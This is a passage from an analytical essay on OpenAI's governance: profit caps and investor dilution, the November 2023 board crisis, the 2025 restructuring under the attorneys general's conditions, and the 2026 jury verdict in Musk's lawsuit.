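How close the first investors were to their cap by then depends on what OpenAI LP was worth when they bought in, which OpenAI did not announce, and on how much later fundraising diluted their stakes. The table assumes a starting value of either $1 billion or $3 billion and uses the valuations that the press reported for later share sales and funding rounds: about $86 billion in early 2024, $157 billion in October 2024, $300 billion in March 2025, $500 billion in October 2025 and $852 billion in March 2026. The last column assumes a cap of 120 times the original investment in 2025 and 144 times in 2026.

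| Starting value | Part of original percentage still held | Value at which a cap of 100 binds | First valuation at or above a fixed cap | First valuation at or above a rising cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | All | $100 billion | October 2024 | October 2024 |
| $1 billion | Half | $200 billion | March 2025 | March 2025 |
| $1 billion | One third | $300 billion | March 2025 | October 2025 |
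| $3 billion | All | $300 billion | March 2025 | October 2025 |
| $3 billion | Half | $600 billion | March 2026 | Not by March 2026 |
| $3 billion | One third | $900 billion | Not by March 2026 | Not by March 2026 |

The rows that assume no dilution are unrealistic. Microsoft reportedly held a 49 per cent economic interest before the reorganisation, and it bought in after the first round, so the earliest investors had probably kept about half of their original percentage or less. If the company was worth $1 billion when they invested, they reached a fixed cap of 100 times their investment in the spring of 2025, around the time Altman announced the cap's removal. If it was worth $3 billion, they were still some way below the cap. In either case their gains were only on paper, since OpenAI was losing money and had no profits to pay out.

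Altman argued that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. But the cap limited investors' returns only if OpenAI was extraordinarily successful. If competition had made such success unlikely, investors would have had little reason to want the cap removed.

This objection is strong for the first round but weaker for later ones. An investor whose return was capped at less than ten times its investment could reach the cap through ordinary commercial success. The January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a return of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion. If that was Microsoft's limit, a single 20 per cent increase would have raised it to about $110 billion. The reorganisation gave Microsoft shares worth about $135 billion, with no limit on their future value. Microsoft therefore had good reason to want the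 cap removed even if it thought AGI was far away.

The critics' question about the cap counts as foresight, though they explained little about how the cap might come to be changed. They saw that a company willing to restructure once might do it again, but they did not foresee that investors in later rounds would press for it. Irpan had expected the investors to lose their money if AGI did not come soon. By October 2025, OpenAI had not declared AGI, and its shares were worth about $500 billion.

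### The board's power in November 2023

The defender on LessWrong had trusted the board more than the cap. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of its six members voted for the dismissal: Sutskever and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

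The legal structure worked as OpenAI had described it in 2019. The directors did not need any investor's permission to dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft's right to approve major decisions evidently did not cover the choice of chief executive, and Microsoft learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

The vote also contradicts the critics' fear that directors with stakes would take over the board. Sutskever, who had a financial stake, voted with the outside directors to dismiss Altman, who had no equity. The most financial pressure on the board came from people outside it.

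Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. On 20 November Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, and Kevin Scott publicly promised that the company would match their pay.

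Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign much more credible. Suppose an employee hoped to sell $2 million of OpenAI shares in a planned sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Without another offer, resigning could have cost her most of that money. If Microsoft replaced it, she would lose little by leaving. Staying after everyone else had left, however, could make her shares almost worthless. Each new signature therefore gave employees who hadn't signed another reason to do so. Employees also signed out of loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's conduct.

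Altman returned after five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat. The old directors kept Altman and Brockman from immediately regaining their board seats and got Altman to accept an investigation, but the decision they cared about most, firing Altman, was reversed.

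The defender was right about the board's legal authority and about who chose its members, but wrong to think that this authority was enough, because a board that can dismiss a chief executive still can't force 700 people to come to work. In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had said allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could well have been true under the Charter, and the investors had signed papers accepting something like it. Employees had also accepted the Charter's priority, but almost all of them were prepared to leave anyway.

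Another explanation for the board's defeat is that it handled the dismissal badly. It gave the public almost no evidence against Altman, warned few of the people it would depend on, and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. A board with a respected successor and a convincing account of its reasons might have kept enough of the staff. The defeat of this board in November 2023 therefore does not show that employees and a wealthy partner would have defeated a better-prepared one.

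### What the dismissal was about

After Altman's dismissal, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. According to the summary, the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors, customers or business partners. Many people had at first seen the dismissal as a fight between safety and profit, the kind of conflict the 2019 structure was supposed to settle. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

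Toner wrote soon after the crisis that the directors had wanted to be able to supervise the company effectively and had not been trying to slow its work. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. That month she and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had spent months collecting evidence of what he called a pattern of deception, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

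These accounts can be reconciled. A board that cannot trust what its chief executive says about safety checks also cannot tell whether the company is safe. The directors may have dismissed Altman without objecting to any particular product. Still, neither account supports the simplest version of the critics' story, in which the board tried to stop a dangerous system and investors overruled it. The financial conflict helps explain who won the struggle for control much more than why it started.

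That weekend, the board also came closer than ever before to the kind of merger OpenAI had discussed in 2019. Reuters reported that the directors had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined. Amodei had objected in 2019 to Microsoft's veto over this kind of merger. Because he turned the proposal down, it is unknown whether Microsoft would have used its veto.

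### Did anyone predict who would have the leverage?

Among the early reactions to OpenAI LP, Irpan's also came closest to predicting the employees' role. He doubted that OpenAI could become another Theranos, the blood-testing company that deceived its investors, because OpenAI's researchers would leave for "every other lab". He saw that they could leave quickly and that OpenAI depended on them. But he expected them to restrain a dishonest company, and did not consider that they might use the threat of leaving against the board.

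Brockman was right to say that employees held the keys to the technology, but his reassurance was a poor guide to how they would use that power. Four years later, they used it to bring back Altman and Brockman after the board, which was legally responsible for protecting the mission, had removed them. Many of the employees presumably believed they were saving the mission.

The directors evidently did not foresee the employees' revolt either, though they had the strongest reason to anticipate it. According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale findings, the board had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Someone on Twitter or inside OpenAI may have predicted the revolt more exactly.

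The forum writer of 2021 was partly right about Microsoft. The writer suggested that Microsoft's employees could slow OpenAI down by cutting off its money and computing power, and so recognised that Microsoft's influence did not depend on a board seat. In 2023 Microsoft could make OpenAI's staff a believable offer to continue the same work under a new employer, because it had computers for them to use and a licence to OpenAI's models. Nobody in the early debate seems to have described this possibility. Microsoft's unused board seat, which critics could see in the terms published in 2019, was a natural thing to worry about, but Microsoft turned out not to need it.

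### What the nonprofit kept and lost in 2025

Later investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but they could put pressure on it without waiting for a crisis. OpenAI reportedly gave those in two large funding rounds the right to reclaim $26.6 billion if it did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had refused to invest because of how the nonprofit governed the company. The economist Luigi Zingales disputed the need for a change, arguing that a cap on returns of 100 times the investment did not really restrict fundraising. His argument is stronger for the first investors than for later ones, whose caps were much lower.

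In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it said the nonprofit would stay in charge. The attorneys general allowed a revised plan to go ahead on 28 October. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval, under rights dating from 2019. Microsoft used those rights to bargain over the structure that had once limited its returns, and agreed in return for its new stake and changes to the partnership.

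The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. It received 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and would receive more if OpenAI's value grew more than tenfold within 15 years. In exchange, it gave up its right to all profits above the caps. It also stopped managing the business directly as general partner, and the corporation's directors could now weigh shareholders' interests in most decisions.

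Whether the Foundation made a good bargain depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let K be the sum of everything OpenAI could ever have owed its investors under fixed caps, and V the total value that it eventually distributes. Ignoring the nonprofit's small share of profits below the caps, it would have received V − K under the old structure, or nothing if V was smaller than K. Under the new one it receives 0.26V, before any dilution or extra shares. The two amounts are equal when

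V = K / 0.74 ≈ 1.35K.

Suppose the old profit caps added up to $1 trillion, with everything beyond that going to the nonprofit. If OpenAI distributes $500 billion, the Foundation gets $130 billion under the new terms, compared with almost nothing under the old ones. If OpenAI distributes $5 trillion, the Foundation gets $1.3 trillion plus its extra shares, compared with $4 trillion under the old terms. The reorganisation therefore leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is an ordinary success and worse off if it succeeds on the scale the caps were designed for. Rising caps would have increased the $1 trillion total over time, making the old terms less generous to the nonprofit.

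The attorneys general's conditions are most relevant to people who worry more about recklessness than about money. The corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. A safety and security committee can demand precautions or stop the release of a model. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's. A majority of the corporation's directors must be independent. The nonprofit has a right to information from the company, including access to its models and staff, and must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before accepting any restriction on its powers. The nonprofit's directors must report to the attorneys general twice a year, and senior people at the corporation must do so every quarter. If OpenAI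 breaks these conditions, the attorneys general can go to court.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the Not For Private Gain letters, welcomed the rule about safety decisions and the committee's power, but pointed out that the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter. A director who approves a risky launch for the corporation would have to judge that decision again for the nonprofit. The independence condition is also weaker than it sounds, because the corporation's own board decides whether a director's outside interests matter.

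In 2019 every major decision was formally subject to the mission, but a board of outsiders had to enforce this almost alone. Since 2025 the mission has had absolute priority in a smaller set of decisions, and two public officials have agreed to monitor OpenAI. The new safety rules may be easier to enforce because they are more specific. They would help less if OpenAI treated a decision that indirectly increases risk, such as raising another $50 billion to train larger models, as a financial matter.

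Irpan's critics had asked in 2019 what would prevent OpenAI from sliding further towards profit. The strongest resistance came from state officials, who were not part of the structure OpenAI had designed. The officials probably preserved some control that the nonprofit would otherwise have lost, although public criticism and Musk's lawsuit were also putting pressure on OpenAI.

### What the jury decided about 2019

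Musk asked a federal court to undo the reorganisation, and the trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May all nine jurors found that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict that day (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

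Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022, respectively, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). A third date, November 2021, presumably applied to the claim against Microsoft.

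Musk testified that he learned the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion, although The Free Press Journal gives the year as 2023. OpenAI answered that the company it created in 2019 and Microsoft's first investment had always been public. The jurors sided with OpenAI. Musk's position was difficult because he had written in September 2020, almost a year before the earliest cut-off, that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

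The verdict is some evidence that the basic facts of the 2019 change were available early enough for Musk to act on them. But Musk, as a founder and former director, had far better access to information than a forum commenter, and a person can know enough to sue without knowing enough to predict what will happen later. The jurors did not have to consider whether outsiders could have foreseen the employees' revolt. At least one important term, Microsoft's approval rights, was also still secret in 2019.

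The court did not decide whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on the case, explains that the jurors first had to decide whether each claim was filed too late. Once they answered yes, the verdict form's instructions were to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or enriched itself unfairly. The verdict also left open whether a donor may bring such a claim. Gonzalez Rogers had excluded the danger of human extinction from the trial, so the jury did not consider the AI-risk critics' main concern.

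The evidence on the merits was enough to justify a trial. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers cited Brockman's November 2017 journal entry. According to The Next Web, Brockman acknowledged in the entry that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if it planned to become a benefit corporation within months. A jury might have found this damning, or it might have accepted OpenAI's argument that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself and had donated without conditions.

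Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). He had not formally appealed when Mondaq published its account, some time after 10 August. Because other claims in the case were unfinished, he first needed the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the ones he had lost. He requested this on 19 May, but she had not granted it. If he appeals, he will have to overcome her view that substantial evidence supported the jury's verdict. Goldman reports that she suggested this would be difficult because when the time limit ran out is largely a question of fact.

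In the claims still to be resolved, Musk and xAI argue that Microsoft's exclusive licence and exclusive supply of computing power, together with limits on OpenAI's investors backing its rivals, restricted competition. Gonzalez Rogers has doubts about these claims too. Swift (2026) quotes her as saying after the trial that there is "a lot of competition in this particular industry". She appointed a mediator in July, and the case was continuing alongside the mediation in August. If the parties do not settle, a court may yet examine, under competition law, the exclusive arrangements that began with Microsoft's investment in 2019.
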